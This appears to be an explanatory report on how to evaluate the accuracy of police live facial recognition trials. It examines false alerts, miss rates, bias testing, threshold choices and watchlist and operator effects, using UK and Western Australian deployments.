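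Cardiff's researchers therefore had to rely on a separate, small field trial, in which the system recognised about 76% of the people enrolled. They call this a "very rudimentary indication of accuracy". Clothing and accessories that covered part of the face made recognition worse. Yeung and Li add that the trial tested the effect of image quality, after the force had added poor pictures from social media to its watchlists, and that police adjusted the lists as a result. The 76% figure doesn't show how much more likely someone with a clear custody photograph is to set off an alert than someone with a blurred holiday snap.

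The evaluation of the live deployments also describes conditions that must have caused misses. The system froze, lagged and crashed when the picture was full of people, and the cameras worked poorly in fading daylight. These failures add no false alerts to the log, so a force that looked only at its alerts might even think the system became more accurate after dark.

The number of volunteers also matters. If 20 people each walk past once and the system flags 14 of them, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. With 200 volunteers, that range would be much narrower.

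The Met still uses a blue list in its operational deployments. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* describes how the system looks for a particular officer working in the area, so that the crew can regularly check that it is running properly. This is a sensible way to notice a failed camera or a frozen computer. It can't replace measuring misses, because an officer whom the software recognises easily will keep setting off alerts even while it misses other people on the watchlist.

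### Western Australia's nine incorrect alerts

Police forces' reporting has changed little, as the largest recent trial shows. Police in Western Australia ran 100 deployments of an NEC system at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September, more than a month before the trial ended, that the police credited the trial with a "tangible increase in community safety".

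The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page gives the final counts:

- 1,380,882 faces scanned
- 292 alerts
- 122 arrests
- 146 registered sex offenders identified and spoken to
- 10 people identified for a welfare check
- 9 incorrect alerts

The police divide the nine by the 1.38 million faces scanned and get 0.00065%, which they describe as a sign of high accuracy. Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, said they were "severely gilding the lily". He proposed waiting to see how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). If half are not convicted, he said, the error rate will be 50%.

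Rowlings is right to be suspicious of the 0.00065% error rate per face. Even if all 292 alerts had been wrong, that rate would have been only 0.02%, and the police could have called the system 99.98% accurate. Officers therefore can't use it to judge whether to trust an alert.

His alternative, convictions, is no better as a measure of facial recognition, because a court decides whether someone committed an offence. The software may correctly identify a man whom a jury later acquits, or it may pick out the wrong man, who is then convicted because he was carrying drugs. Convictions may instead help to show whether the arrests were worthwhile.

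Nine of the 292 alerts (3.1%) were wrong, so precision was about 97%, far better than in London in 2018 and 2019. However, the published outcomes add up to only 287, which leaves at least five alerts unexplained. If those five were also wrong, precision was about 95%.

The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine false alerts led to an interaction with the person. The force also says that officers check every alert before acting on it. Either officers caught no false alerts on the screen, or the count of nine excludes the ones they caught. The five unexplained alerts might be among those. The force could settle this by publishing the officer's decision and the outcome for each alert.

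A precision of 97% doesn't measure how many wanted people the system missed, and the police give no figure for that. They say they used a "conservative" threshold to keep incorrect alerts down, which normally means more misses. Suppose 283 alerts were correct. The published counts would be the same whether the system flagged 90% of listed people and missed about 31, or flagged half and missed 283.

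The force now plans an internal evaluation covering system performance, operational effectiveness, community impact and governance. The evaluators won't be able to calculate the miss rate from the logs unless staff placed volunteers in the crowd during the deployments and recorded each pass.

### When a trial finds no errors

Some trials report no false alerts. The true error rate may still be above zero, but the result limits how high it is likely to be. Statisticians estimate that limit with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n when n independent cases produce no errors.

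The rule follows from asking how lucky a bad system would have to be. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through one case without an error is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true error rate were higher than this, a trial of size n would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time.

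The Home Office tried live facial recognition on passengers at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025. It aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1% and, across eight deployments, counted about 7,500 faces and no incorrect alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/7,500, or 0.04%, which supports the claim that the system met its target.

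A shorter trial would not have shown that the error rate was below the 0.1% target. The Home Office's data, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), show 2,038 faces and no alerts of any kind in the first three days. The upper bound was then 3/2,038, or about 0.15%, which is above the target. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 faces without an error, and matching NPL's 0.017% would take nearly 18,000.

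The same rule applies to misses, where n is the number of volunteers and is usually much smaller. If 60 volunteers walk past and the system finds them all, the miss rate is probably below 5%. For very small groups, the rule overstates the bound. With eight volunteers, as in Nice, it gives 38%, while the exact formula gives 31%. The rule works only when there are no errors. For Western Australia's nine errors, the usual calculation gives a range, allowing for chance, of about 4 to 17 errors, or roughly 0.0003% to 0.0012% of faces.

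A system that rarely raises an alert will also raise few false ones, even if it misses many of the people on its list. The Holyhead figures put an upper bound on false alerts, but they don't show how many listed passengers the system missed.

The assumption of independence needs the most care, because errors in facial recognition tend to cluster around particular people. The South Wales evaluation's glossary uses the term "lamb" for someone whose type of face generates many false matches. If a watchlist contains no lambs, thousands of people may pass without a false alert, but the next list may produce several in an afternoon. Misses can cluster among volunteers in the same way. If one officer walks past 60 times without a miss, this shows only that the system recognises her, so applying the rule of three with n as 60 would be badly misleading.

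## Judging whether an accuracy result holds elsewhere

An accuracy rate depends on the cameras, photographs, light and people in the test, so it may not hold elsewhere. Essex Police faced this problem in 2025, when two teams tested its LFR system, which uses Corsight software. With the threshold at 55, NPL measured a TPIR of 89%, while researchers at the University of Cambridge measured 50.7%. In Essex, the system would miss about one wanted person in nine if NPL's figure holds there, and about half if Cambridge's does.

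### Two tests at the same threshold

NPL reused the video from its earlier test of the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police use, and filmed no one in Essex. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes how NPL collected the video at five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. About 400 people, mostly extras from acting agencies, mixed with the crowd and walked through the zone of recognition about ten times each. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every walk, which gave NPL a log of almost 4,000 passes.

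For the 2026 test, published by Science & Technology in Policing, NPL replayed the video through Corsight's software. To measure TPIR, it put the participants' photographs on a watchlist with about 180,000 custody photographs. It then removed the participants' photographs and ran the video again, so any alert a participant triggered had to be false.

The Cambridge researchers, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, ran their test with 188 paid actors at a live deployment in Chelmsford in February 2025. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's review of how LFR affects different groups, describes the study as a broad replication of NPL's 2022 work under realistic conditions. The 50.7% figure comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The Cambridge report also covers who appears on watchlists and whether deployments affect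 crime.

Reusing the 2022 video allows a fair comparison between vendors. NEC's software had also reached 89%, so the two products seem about equally good at finding people in those conditions. But all five days were bright and sunny, and NPL used watchlist photographs from the same day as the video, so NPL can't tell from this material how well any product works on a dark afternoon or with a ten-year-old photograph.

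### What could explain the gap

Neither chance nor the length of the watchlist can explain a gap of 39 percentage points. With 188 people, the margin of error is at most about seven points either way. NPL's list was about 90 times as long as Essex's, which averages 2,000 images, and a longer list, if anything, makes correct recognition slightly harder.

The camera set-up is a better candidate. In Cardiff in 2022, extreme heat made the cameras malfunction, and the crew replaced them with a single camera, without making the usual adjustments. Faces were then smaller in the picture and turned further from the camera, and NEC's software recognised far fewer people. Accuracy recovered when Mansfield reran the video with settings that accepted smaller and more angled faces. Loosening two detection settings slightly for the London video raised the overall TPIR from 85% to 89%, though it added a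 few false alerts.

Detection settings can have even larger effects. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system failed to find a face in 22% of the test images at its default minimum distance between the eyes. Lowering that minimum cut the figure to 3.3%. NPL counted undetected faces as misses, but evaluators who leave them out can make a system look much better than it is.

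Crowding also affects accuracy. In the 2022 test, NEC's TPIR was 91% when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera and 85% when more did. But the effects NPL measured are much smaller than 39 points. Even on the worst of the five days, Corsight's software recognised 84% of participants.

The other explanations are conjecture. The light in Chelmsford in February was probably weaker than in London in July, and the actors may have worn hats, hoods or scarves. NPL had told its participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Older or poorer watchlist photographs would also have lowered recognition. Corsight changed its software after seeing the Cambridge results. If the two teams ran different versions, a score of 55 may not have meant the same thing in both tests.

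The researchers may also have counted passes differently. If an actor walks past outside the zone of recognition and someone still logs a pass, it counts as a miss that the system could not have avoided. For this to explain the whole gap, about 43% of Cambridge's logged passes would have to have been outside the zone (0.507 ÷ 0.893 ≈ 0.57). That seems far too many, but even 10% would lower the measured rate by about nine percentage points.

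A small check by the force fits Cambridge's figure better than NPL's. At a deployment in Southend in October 2024, the system ran at a threshold of 55 and raised five alerts, one of them false. Police later reran the video at 40 and got four more alerts, for people who looked like those on the watchlist. If all four were correct, the system had found only four of eight listed people at 55. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 lost only 6% of the correct matches. However, nobody confirmed who the four people were. At NPL's false alert rate for a threshold of 40, the 39,401 faces in the Southend crowd would produce about eight false alerts, so some or all of the four may have been lookalikes.

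Running the Chelmsford video through the version that NPL tested, using NPL's rules for counting passes, would help narrow down the cause. A result near 51% would point to the conditions in the video, and a result near 89% would point to the software or the counting. This test is possible only if somebody kept the video, since the force normally deletes its footage within 31 days. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the independent committee that advises the force on data ethics suggested bringing NPL and Cambridge together as a first step to work out why their results differ.

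### When "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The two studies also seemed to disagree about bias, though both found that the software recognised Black men best. In Cambridge's test it recognised about ten more Black people than white people in every 100, a statistically significant difference. NPL measured recognition rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but did not find the differences between groups significant and classed the system as equitable at 55. A wanted person who is easier to recognise is more likely to be arrested. Bland told Wilding and Booth that this warranted further investigation.

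"Not significant" means that chance alone could plausibly have produced the observed difference. It doesn't mean that the groups are equal, because a small test can easily miss a real gap. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest gap worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of individual recognition rates, which was about 18 points in NPL's data. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. Detecting a five-point gap takes 2 × 7.84 × 324 ÷ 25, or about 203 people in each group. NPL had 111 Black participants and 168 white ones. With groups of that size, the test would detect a real gap of five points only about two times in three, and a real gap of three points about three times in ten.

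The formula uses the number of people rather than the number of walks, and NPL likewise began by calculating a recognition rate for each participant. If NPL had treated each walk as independent, the 3.2-point gap between Black and white participants would have looked clearly significant.

A system can meet NPL's criteria more easily when the test is small. In both its studies, NPL treated a system as equitable if differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant, so almost any software would pass a test with 20 participants. In the 2023 study, NEC's software recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else, but NPL classed this seven-point gap as not significant because the p-value was 0.051, just above the cut-off of 0.05.

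Researchers can use equivalence testing to show that two groups are equal for practical purposes. Before the test, they choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can conclude that the groups are equivalent. The table applies an illustrative margin of five points to NPL's results for Corsight.

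| Groups | Gap in TPIR | 90% interval | Result with a five-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | 1.9 points | −1.1 to 4.9 | Equivalent, but only just |
| Black and white participants | 3.2 points | −0.3 to 6.7 | Undecided |
| Black men and white men | 7.8 points | 3.7 to 11.9 | Not shown to be equivalent, and probably different |

NPL reported that none of these differences was significant. For Black men and white men, it relied on a test of six groups at once, which gave a p-value of 0.15. Comparing only those two groups gives a gap about three times its standard error, which chance would produce only two or three times in a thousand. This overstates the evidence, because the two groups were picked after seeing the results as the highest and lowest of six. Multiplying the probability by 15, the number of possible pairs, corrects for this and still gives only about 3%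 or 4%. Part of the gap may be due to the day, because more Black participants attended on 28 July, when recognition was best.

Cambridge's ten-point gap and NPL's three-point gap between Black and white participants may also be more similar than they look. When a system recognises nearly everyone, recognition rates can't differ much between groups. In NPL's test, the odds of recognition were about 1.4 times as high for Black participants as for white ones. At a TPIR of around 50%, the same odds ratio would produce a gap of about eight points.

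The evidence on false matches is thinner. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified in Cambridge's study were Black, although only a quarter of the sample was Black. If false matches fell on people at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Three or more would be Black about 17% of the time, so the result depends heavily on a single person. The Cambridge report called the pattern "unlikely to be due to chance alone", but Jennings summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications.

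At lower thresholds, NPL's results support Cambridge's concern. At a threshold of 55, the seven false alerts involved only three participants, and one Black woman accounted for five of them. At 50, Black participants, who made up 28% of the sample, accounted for 19 of the 21 false alerts, and White participants had none.

Group differences can also change with image quality. The forensic study found negligible differences between groups on passport photographs but large ones on CCTV stills and video, where some Asian and Afro-Caribbean groups had two to three times the average false match rate. A test on clear photographs therefore can't establish that error rates will be equal across groups on a street camera.

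### A threshold from another vendor's test

In an earlier equality assessment, Essex Police said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to make false alerts equitable across groups. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported that this figure came from NPL's 2023 test of NEC's software, which Essex does not use.

NPL had good reasons to recommend a threshold of 0.6 for NEC's product. It was the default setting, and only seven of the roughly 400 participants had false alerts at that threshold, too few to show an imbalance. At lower thresholds more participants had false alerts, and at 0.56 the imbalance against Black participants was statistically significant. But these results are for NEC's scores, which are not on the same scale as Corsight's.

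On the 2022 video, NEC's software raised 10 to 12 false alerts at 0.6, depending on the detection settings, and Corsight's raised two at 60. NPL found that raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 roughly halves the false alerts, so the Corsight setting closest to NEC's 0.6 is about 52 or 53. The borrowed figure of 60 was therefore stricter than necessary on false alerts, but this was luck, and with another product it could have been too lenient. According to Jennings, Essex ran every deployment at 55 instead.

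The force's own testing could not have established a safe threshold either. In July 2024, officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities tried out the system, and the force judged a threshold of 45 safe because there were no false alerts. NPL later estimated one false alert per 8,300 passes at that threshold with a list of 1,800 images. At that rate, the officers would have had to walk past about 25,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

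Essex also cited results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which put Corsight's false match rate between 0.0005 and 0.0011 for four demographic groups. The assessment presented the difference of 0.0006 as a sign of low bias, although the highest rate was more than twice the lowest. Computer Weekly found no support for the 0.0006 figure on NIST's website.

Those rates are also for comparing one face with one photograph, not with a whole watchlist. If each comparison had an independent 0.0011 chance of a false match, a passer-by compared with 2,000 photographs would have about an 89% chance of at least one false match. Police therefore have to run LFR at a much stricter setting, where the differences between groups may not be the same.

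After receiving both studies, Essex asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, about the threshold. He advised that lowering it from 55 to 51 would raise the identification rate by 1.7 points, which was not necessarily worth the extra false alerts. That estimate came from NPL's test. The gain could be much larger in Chelmsford, where half the listed people scored below 55, if many of them scored just below it. The Cambridge researchers recommended a lower threshold, but the force kept 55.

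### Checking the force's error rates

On its website, Essex Police puts the chance of a false alert at "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one per 57,000 faces. But one in 57,000 is about 0.002%, a hundred times lower. The two figures seem to come from NPL's results for watchlists of different sizes. The rate was 0.17% with 180,000 images and one in 57,000 with 1,800.

The force's counts of faces conflict as well. Its website and Jennings both give four false alerts in 76 deployments, but the website gives more than 108,000 faces, or at most one false alert per 27,000 faces, while Jennings gives 2,586,230, or about one per 647,000. The larger count is more believable. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) says the force had already reported 383,356 match attempts over its first 38 deployments.

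NPL's results make it possible to check the number of false alerts too. The false alert rate rises roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so:

expected false alerts = faces scanned × FPIR in the test × (actual list size ÷ test list size)

At NPL's rate of one false alert per 57,000 faces, adjusted for an average watchlist of 2,000 instead of 1,800, scanning 2,586,230 faces would produce about 50 false alerts. Essex reported four. The count has stayed low since the force resumed deployments. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 353,000 match attempts without a false match, compared with about seven expected from the same calculation.

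The makeup of the crowd could explain part of the shortfall. At a threshold of 55, all the false alerts in NPL's test were for Black or Asian participants, who probably made up a larger share of its sample than of the crowds in Essex. The system may also count the same passer-by several times, which would inflate the face count.

Alternatively, faces on the Essex cameras may get lower scores in general, perhaps because of poorer light or sharper angles. This would explain both the few false alerts and Cambridge's low TPIR. A threshold of 55 would then be stricter in Essex than in NPL's test, and the force could lower it with less risk than NPL's figures suggest. Police could test this by comparing the scores of volunteers in Essex with those in the 2022 video.

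The formula also assumes that the force's watchlist photographs resemble those in the test. On 26 August 2025 the system wrongly matched a passer-by to a side-on photograph of a missing child, with a score of 75.46. In NPL's test, which used custody photographs, no false alert scored above 61. On its website, Essex Police blames all four false alerts on poor-quality images, but Jennings describes one of the photographs as of reasonable quality. The missing child's picture was also well above the recommended file size, according to Jennings, though file size does not show whether a face is turned sideways.

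### Reweighting a result for a new site

If a test measured accuracy separately under different conditions, a force can estimate accuracy for a different mix of those conditions by reweighting. The force multiplies the true positive identification rate (TPIR) measured under each condition by the share of passes it expects under that condition, then adds the results.

Suppose a force plans to use NEC's software on a busy shopping street, where 90% of passes will happen when more than 70 people a minute walk towards the camera. The shares for the 2022 test below are inferred from its averages.

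| People walking towards the camera | TPIR in the test | Share of passes in the test | Share at the new site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 70 a minute | 91% | About two thirds | 10% |
| More than 70 a minute | 85% | About one third | 90% |
| All passes | 89% | | 85.6% |

The force should expect to find about 86% of listed people (0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 85%), rather than the 89% in the test.

Mansfield used a similar method to adjust false alert rates for the makeup of a watchlist. He worked out how often participants falsely matched photographs from each group, then scaled those results to the number of such photographs on a typical list. At a threshold of 0.56 and with a list of 10,000 based on the Met's arrests, Black women had the highest estimated rate, one in 920. With a list of 1,000 based on arrests in South Wales, white men had the highest estimated rate, one in 32,000. The group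 most exposed to false alerts therefore changed with the watchlist, even with the same software and threshold.

Reweighting can go wrong when conditions interact. On the most crowded day in 2022, NEC's software recognised 91% of people taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of them. If a force is looking for missing teenagers in a similar crowd and 80% of them are shorter than 170 cm, it should expect a TPIR of about 80% (0.8 × 77% + 0.2 × 91%). Adjusting only for the crowd would leave out the effect of height. But dividing a test into finer categories leaves fewer people in each, which makes the estimates less certain. The 77% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way.

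The method fails when the new site has conditions that the test did not include. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest input. Corsight's results for the five days ranged from 84% to 93%, so no mix of those days could produce Cambridge's 50.7%. A force couldn't give winter days more weight, because the 2022 video contains none.

In that case the force needs to run a test at the new site, but the test can be small. If 50 volunteers each walk past once, a system with a TPIR of 89% should find about 45 of them, and one with a TPIR of 51% about 25. Fifty people are too few for a precise estimate, but if the system found only 30, the force would know not to rely on the 89% figure.

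## Accounting for the choices operators make

Reweighting can adjust a result for a different crowd or watchlist, but only for differences that somebody recorded. In a police pilot, officers create many of the differences themselves when they decide where to park the van, whose photographs to load, who sits at the screen and which alerts to follow up. They may have good reasons for each decision, but the trial measures how the tool performs under those decisions, and another force may decide differently.

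### Where and when the cameras run

The clearest evidence that results from early sites can mislead comes from research on household energy use. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines a programme by the company Opower, which mails American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 electricity utilities had run 111 randomised trials of the programme, covering 8.6 million households. Each trial's results were reliable for its own site because households were chosen at random to receive the reports.

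Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the savings in the next 101. He adjusted for differences between the households, much as a police force might reweight an accuracy result for a new street. The predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. The typical saving was around 2%, according to press reports, so the error was between a fifth and a third of the typical saving.

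Utilities in environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the energy-saving programme early, and their customers responded to it more. Utilities also began with the heaviest energy users, who cut back the most, and added other households later. Allcott points out that starting with the most responsive people makes sense when money is limited. But it makes early results a poor guide to later ones, even though nobody rigged the trials, and repeating the trial at similar sites doesn't help. He concluded that even 111 trials might not allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

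The bias can also be in the opposite direction. An organisation that likes to try new programmes may already have several good ones, so another would add less.

A police force choosing sites for LFR will probably start where it expects to find wanted people. Suppose it has 40 suitable sites, and deployments average three arrests at the best ten and one at the other 30. A pilot at the best ten would average three arrests per deployment, but a force that used all 40 equally would average 1.5. British police are now adding dozens of vans, and some of these will probably go to places that earlier crews did not choose.

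In London, some police choices probably made the system look less useful than it could have been. Fussey and Murray report that briefings for the Soho deployments described violence that peaked at weekends between 11 pm and 4 am, but the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday from roughly 8 am to 4 pm. For the second Stratford deployment, police cited crime figures for the whole borough but put the cameras in a shopping centre some distance from the places with the most offences.

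The police chose the Soho hours because they wanted to test the cameras in daylight and didn't want to move stretched night teams on a weekend before Christmas. Fewer violent suspects probably walked past at those hours, so the trial may have understated how many the system would find on a Saturday night. But the cameras also had better light, so the trial may have overstated how reliably the system would recognise each suspect at night.

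Events during a deployment can also change which hours the trial covers. The first Romford deployment ended early, at about 4.30 pm, because too many officers were busy arresting people who had avoided the cameras.

A force can look for site-selection bias by comparing correct alerts per hour at its first sites with those at sites it added later. A fall suggests that it used the best sites first, but publicity could also cause one. Some officers blamed publicity for the single alert in ten hours at the second Stratford deployment, and one said that by the afternoon the whole neighbourhood knew about the trial. The force should therefore also record the sites it considered and rejected, so that it can test some of them later.

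### Who goes on the watchlist

The watchlist determines how many people there are to find and how easy they are to recognise. Met staff usually started from a database of arrest warrants, which contained no photographs. They then looked up each person in other systems and sometimes took screenshots of custody photographs and cropped them by hand.

Preparing the lists took so long that they were always somewhat out of date. The Met had promised to review each list within two days of a deployment, but it compiled the Soho list almost two weeks beforehand. Officers there stopped a man listed for serious violence, who said the courts had already dealt with the case. A more current database showed that he was wanted for malicious communications, a lesser offence that probably wouldn't have put him on the list. The software had matched him correctly, but to an outdated entry. An evaluator needs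 to record both facts, because better software would not have prevented the problem.

The criteria for adding people to the watchlist were also loose at first. In Stratford, officers mentioned violence but also undefined offences of "local interest". From Soho onwards, people had to be wanted for a violent offence. At least once, officers asked to add names minutes before a deployment. Some officers told Fussey and Murray that staff also took entries straight from crime reports, which include unfiltered statements by victims and witnesses. Others in the Met disputed this.

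At the 2017 Champions League final, South Wales Police marked people on its watchlist red if they posed a serious risk to public safety, amber if they had previous convictions for more serious offences, and green if they were of possible interest but posed no immediate risk. For concerts, the force listed people known for stealing phones or picking pockets around Britain. It did not tell its Cardiff evaluators, Davies and colleagues, how serious an offence had to be for someone to be listed, and the lists changed from event to event, so the evaluators could not determine how the choice of people affected the results.

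The force also began to choose whom to list partly by their photographs. Excluding matches to the police's own test list, 15 people accounted for more than a quarter of all matches at the final, and 13 of them were listed with photographs not taken in a custody suite. Afterwards, the force loaded only good custody photographs. This was a sensible way to reduce false alerts, but it also left out anyone the police had no such photograph of. If one of those people walks past the camera, it doesn't count as a miss, because they aren't on the list. Evaluators should therefore ask how many people the force wanted to find but could not list.

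A force can also make its system look worse by listing many people who are unlikely to be in the area, which adds false alerts but few correct ones.

Essex Police makes a new watchlist for every deployment and records beforehand why it included the people on it. For less serious offences, it usually lists only people from the town where the van will be. The College of Policing (2022) advises forces to base each list on an intelligence case and review it before each deployment. These rules make it harder to add people arbitrarily, but a force can follow them without knowing which groups of people end up on its lists.

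University of Cambridge researchers studied the demographics of Essex Police's watchlists between January and June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Their study matters because the force collects demographic data on its watchlists only for special analyses. The force explains that it lists people based on crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics.

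A list can over-represent an ethnic group even if nobody considers ethnicity when compiling it, because crime data and intelligence depend partly on whom officers have stopped and investigated before. The fact that ethnicity wasn't considered is therefore a weak reason not to check the list for over-representation.

The force also says its review of past deployments found no sign of disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. But a review of what happens after alerts can't detect bias in who was put on the watchlist. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people wanted for the relevant offences but 30% of the watchlist. If the software and the officers treat everyone on the list alike, the group will account for about 30% of the correct alerts, stops and arrests, and every step after the alert will look fair.

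To find the disparity, the force would have to compare the people on the list with everyone it could have listed under the same criteria. A comparison with the town's population would not isolate the disparity, because it would also reflect differences in offending, reporting and earlier policing.

### Who runs the tool

South Wales Police trained 38 operators for the Champions League final. An engineer from the vendor, NEC, taught the main session, which lasted about three hours, and NEC staff were available to help during the event. Operators who joined later received only brief instructions from a colleague. The later deployments therefore used newer software with some less thoroughly trained operators, and these two changes could have had opposite effects on the results.

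A pilot's results usually overstate later performance if its staff are keener or better supported than the people who will run the tool routinely. In a survey after the final, 84% of the operators who replied said they would volunteer again. Some of the Met's street teams included "super-recognisers", officers the force considers unusually good at identifying faces. An ordinary crew may not have any.

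A pilot can also understate performance, because its staff are still learning. Experience with similar equipment doesn't always help. Davies and colleagues saw officers who were used to CCTV zoom the cameras out to follow people's movements, but the software needed a close view of each face.

A force can detect these effects by recording an anonymous code for the operator with every decision and comparing operators who worked on similar deployments. It can also assign staff to shifts at random, because if the most experienced operators always work the biggest events, nobody can tell whether the results come from the operators or from the crowd.

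Support for operators may also weaken after a pilot. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited five forces' use of facial recognition. It called for better senior oversight, staff training and record keeping, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

### Which alerts officers act on

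Davies and colleagues argue that the results of what they prefer to call "assisted" facial recognition depend on the software, the operators and the force's procedures together. If so, a force can't expect to get another force's results just by buying the same software.

The London trials show how much the role operators play can vary. The table breaks down the alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed. Any discrepancies in the totals are due to officers losing someone in the crowd.

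| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected by officers | People stopped | Correct matches among those stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stratford, both days | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, first day | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, second day | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, first day | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, second day | 15 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

In Stratford, officers accepted every alert and were wrong every time. They later became more willing to reject alerts, which Fussey and Murray suggest may reflect a more critical view of the technology. But the share they rejected went up and down. It was two thirds on the second day in Soho and a quarter on the first day in Romford. The Met had brought in better cameras by then, which may have improved the alerts, so the rejection rate alone can't show whether officers' judgement improved.

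Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street team while they were still deciding whether the match was credible. Each time, officers then tried to stop the person. At the second Romford deployment, the team's policy was to intervene if officers in the van disagreed.

Street officers in Romford had handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. They never overruled a decision to stop someone, but they often overruled a decision not to. The devices also showed possible matches below the system's threshold of 0.55, so street officers saw weaker matches than the control room did.

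Officers had a reason to hurry. In Stratford the street team stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person reached the team within seconds. Placing the team further away would have given the control room more time, but made it easier to lose people. A description sent early lets the team find someone before he disappears, and officers could then keep him in view until the control room decides whether to stop him. For this to work, they need to know whether a radio message means "watch" or "stop".

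Officers were told at briefings never to treat an alert as sufficient on its own, but an officer at one briefing called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Officers were also told to give the alert as their reason for asking the name of anyone they stopped. In practice, the alert could become the grounds for the stop, and officers relied on the identity check to correct mistakes they should have caught earlier.

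That check can be frightening for someone who has done nothing wrong. In Romford, five plainclothes officers responding to an alert on a handheld device surrounded a 14-year-old schoolboy and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room rejected the match only after they had stopped him.

The term "assisted" is therefore accurate in that officers make the decision, but it may lead readers to assume more independent judgement than officers always exercise. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021), drawing on both the London and South Wales trials, argue that police discretion affects what the technology can do, and that the technology and the setting also affect how officers use their discretion.

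The system will look inaccurate on the street if a team accepts almost every alert, and accurate if the team accepts only obvious matches, though the team will then miss more wanted people. Evaluators can detect such differences by comparing how often teams accept alerts with similar scores.

The same problem arises in retrospective searches, where operators have more time. With the older algorithm in South Wales, several operators who found a possible match raised the minimum score and ran the search again. If the same picture came back, they became more confident. The second search gave them no new evidence, because it only showed that the picture's score was above the new minimum, which they could have seen from the score itself.

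Police also rely on human checking to make up for known faults in the software. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, a government page about a system for retrospective searches, reports that police are confident their training and working practices protect the public from the bias found in testing. The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine this and expected the inspection to start before the end of March 2026. Inspectors will need reliable records to judge the police's claim, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the regulator's audits found lower compliance for retrospective searches than for live ones. If operators don't record which matches they rejected and why, an inspector can confirm that someone checked the pictures but can't tell whether the checks caught errors.

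### Learning the truth about only some alerts

An evaluator usually learns whether an alert was right only if officers pursue it. This is called selective verification, and it distorts the results because officers pursue the alerts that look convincing, and only when someone is free. At a boxing match in Cardiff, an operator wanted officers to stop a woman the system had flagged, but no team was available.

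The rugby results from South Wales show how large the effect can be. Operators judged 22 of 48 alerts at the Six Nations matches to be correct, giving the headline figure of 46%. But Davies and colleagues found a clear outcome from the street for only 12 of the 22, and seven of those were wrong. Even if the other ten were all right, operators would have correctly accepted only 15 of the 48 alerts, or 31%.

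The figures that forces publish today leave a similar gap. For 16 recent deployments, Essex Police lists 145 alerts, all "positive", but only 118 "positive interventions". If a positive intervention means that officers confirmed the person's identity, 27 alerts were counted as correct without that check, and precision could be anywhere between 81% and 100%. One deployment also has an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alert. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or the record may be wrong.

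London provides rare evidence about rejected alerts. At the second Romford deployment, according to Fussey and Murray, street officers stopped four people whose matches the control room had rejected or later rejected. Officers arrested one of them, who was a correct match. The street officers chose whom to stop, presumably those who looked most like the photographs, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of all rejected alerts were correct.

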